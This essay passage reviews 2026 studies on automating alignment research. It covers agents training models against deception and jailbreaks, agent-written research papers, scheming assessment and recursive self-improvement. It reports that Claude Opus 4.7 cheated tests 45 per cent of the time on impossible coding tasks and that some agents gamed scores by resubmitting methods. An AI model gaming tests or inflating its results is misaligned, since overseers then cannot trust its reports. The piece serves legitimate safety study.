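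AI could also do some of the alignment research, which would reduce the time needed for it. Carlsmith argues that people should first aim to build an AI that can safely do all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. His reason is that this can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence and is probably much easier.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested a narrower ability. They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, flattery and complying with jailbreaks. For each kind, five agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 searched for ways to train a small open model to behave better. The agents began with a shared survey of the literature and could see one another's results. They worked for up to 48 hours and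 tested each method with about half an hour of training on one GPU.

For every benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score a method had closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this figure across three to five benchmarks. If a method closes 0.5, 0.5 and 0.04 of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 0.35 but the geometric mean is only 0.22, so an agent can't score well if it neglects one benchmark. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

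The top method for each of the ten failures also improved the model's score on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The improvement carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. In nearly every comparison, the trained models also behaved better in longer simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because only the agents could learn from their results and try again. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so it somewhat overstates their performance. The strongest researchers at AI companies might also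 have produced better ideas with more time and resources.

In an early test on a more advanced model, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an unfinished version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the Opus model's alignment score reached 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. This is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise the same kind of score that the researchers used to judge the result.

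The study does not test whether AI can find failures that nobody has learned to measure. Anthropic announced the work in August under the title *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026). The paper's own title is more accurate because it drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents a less clearly defined task. They used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting data unlike a model's training data. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the AI model, and computing power for experiments. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers.

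The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty GPU servers and ran hundreds of experiments, but both papers were clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents' first hypotheses resembled the authors' early ideas, but the agents abandoned the ambitious ones after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. When an AI reviewer rejected their drafts, they usually added caveats and kept the same approach. Both agents stopped with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol made many of the same mistakes when the team gave it one of the questions.

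Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the work, and some of the study's leaders were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The leaders disclosed this and asked twelve collaborators for predictions beforehand. The median prediction was a 30 per cent chance that the reviewers would give a paper at least a "weak accept". Most of those who commented on the engineering wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on endless errors.

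Both studies used Claude Opus 4.8 in their main experiments, so a difference between models cannot explain the different outcomes. The outcomes more likely differed because the agents in one study had a score to improve, while those in the other had to decide what would count as an answer. The human comparisons were also unfair: Chen's to the human researchers, who got only one attempt, and Kirgis's to the agents, which had six days for questions that the authors had studied for months.

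In September 2026, OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But it also reported that humans had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI's staff still set research priorities and decided which results to pursue, and very little of the agents' output was high-level planning.

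Work published in October supports this. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) examined how people direct research agents in creating benchmarks and found that people are still pivotal, especially in coming up with ideas. It also found that current agents were not good enough at finding "hacks", or cheating, in a test designed to measure that ability. *ReSI* (2026) describes an automated loop for improving a model's safety in which every update has to pass a fixed test. The fixed test stops the system from changing the standard it is judged by, but someone still has to choose that standard.

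### Should people move to choosing problems?

One conclusion is that people should leave to AI whatever they can easily check, and spend their own time on choosing problems and on conceptual work. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, supports much of this. He distinguishes three kinds of work: running experiments, working out what to aim for and how to measure it, and engineering a particular system to be more aligned. AI developers will automate experiments anyway, because capabilities research needs the same skills. Safety researchers therefore have little reason to speed this up, but more reason to decide which metrics AI agents should try to improve.

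Suppose experiments take up 80 per cent of a project's time and choosing what to measure takes up the other 20. If AI makes the experiments ten times faster, the project takes 0.8 ÷ 10 + 0.2 = 0.28 of the original time. Choosing what to measure now accounts for 0.2 ÷ 0.28, or about 71 per cent, of that time. Making the experiments another ten times faster would cut the remaining time by about a quarter, while halving the time spent choosing would cut it by more than a third.

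Chen's results suggest that proposing another training method for an existing benchmark may no longer be a good use of an expert's time. In 30 further runs, agents that started with a human researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. All the agents had read papers by human researchers, so this doesn't mean that human ideas are useless. Building a benchmark for a failure that has none is probably still a good use of an expert's time, because without one the agents have nothing to improve.

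Automation also changes the case for slow theoretical work. If AI could do ten years of theory in a few months in 2029, a theorist's work today would matter mainly for what it made possible before then. That argument assumes people could tell whether the AI's theory was right. A theorist such as Wentworth could answer that people need a theory of their own to judge it.

Cotton-Barratt would also like to automate conceptual research, but he thinks it will be harder because there is no reliable signal of progress. To get there, Carlsmith would first automate the experimental work that people know how to evaluate, then use large amounts of that work to test ways of checking conceptual research.

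### Should people work on making AI research trustworthy?

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute are less comfortable with this division of labour. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), they argue that automated research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe even if no AI is trying to deceive them. The problem is work that has no clear standard of success and that people judge badly in systematic ways, such as deciding which research directions deserve resources. If this argument is right, people who choose the problems may still steer the whole effort wrongly.

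Another example is combining many pieces of evidence into one judgement about whether the next model is scheming. Suppose an agent produces ten reassuring studies, and each result is three times as likely if the model isn't scheming as if it is. If the studies were independent and we started from even odds, they would reduce the chance of scheming to about 1 in 59,000.

Now suppose that all ten studies depend on the same assumption about how models behave, and that there is a 10 per cent chance the assumption is wrong. If it is wrong, the studies would look reassuring whether or not the model was scheming. After ten reassuring results, the chance of scheming would be about 9 per cent, and a hundred more studies based on that assumption would hardly reduce it.

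Human researchers share assumptions too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with AI. Many copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, including some that reviewers aren't used to finding. Training a model to please human judges removes only the errors they notice. Alignment researchers can't safely wait for a failure to expose the rest.

Their case rests mainly on argument, though they cite some warning signs. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time on coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in only 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 per cent). In most of those, the agents resubmitted the same method to try for a luckier score. The agents made little effort to avoid detection.

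Given this conclusion, researchers could repeat the 2022 scalable oversight trial, in which ordinary people stood in for outmatched overseers, using tasks that involve combining related pieces of evidence. One team could hide errors in a collection of papers, and another could try to find them with AI assistance. Researchers could also ask agents to repeat finished projects that were not in their training data, which is close to what Kirgis and colleagues did.

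That study also shows why researchers need to test AI reviewers on good papers as well as bad ones. The agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft, but both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

### Should anyone rely on handing the work over?

*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (November 2026) accepts that AI can help but calls fully automated alignment research "a contradiction in terms". In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. If people start this process and leave an AI in charge of alignment, building that AI is the last alignment work they do, and by then they have either aligned the combined system or failed to. The paper argues that people probably couldn't get this last step right without a good understanding of what might go wrong.

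The objection is strong against any plan in which people stop checking the work. It is weaker against Carlsmith's milestone, because an AI could do expert-level research while people kept evaluating its work and stepping in when they found problems. The disagreement is then about how long such supervision would remain effective, which Bowkis and colleagues want people to study.

Carlsmith also considers what would happen if nobody automated alignment research. Alignment might be easy enough to solve with a little human work, or timelines might be long. Governments might agree to a lasting pause, or AI might help scientists emulate human brains and so create faster human researchers. He thinks it would be unwise to count on any of these, so he wants people to try very hard to make automation work.

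He still thinks it is extremely important to hold back capabilities, because even good automated researchers would need time and computing power. OpenAI is building such researchers but admits that it does not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules at about the same time. Support for slowing down therefore comes both from people who doubt that anyone should hand the work over and from some who are trying to automate it, and both groups have reason to assign some people to work on ways to slow down.
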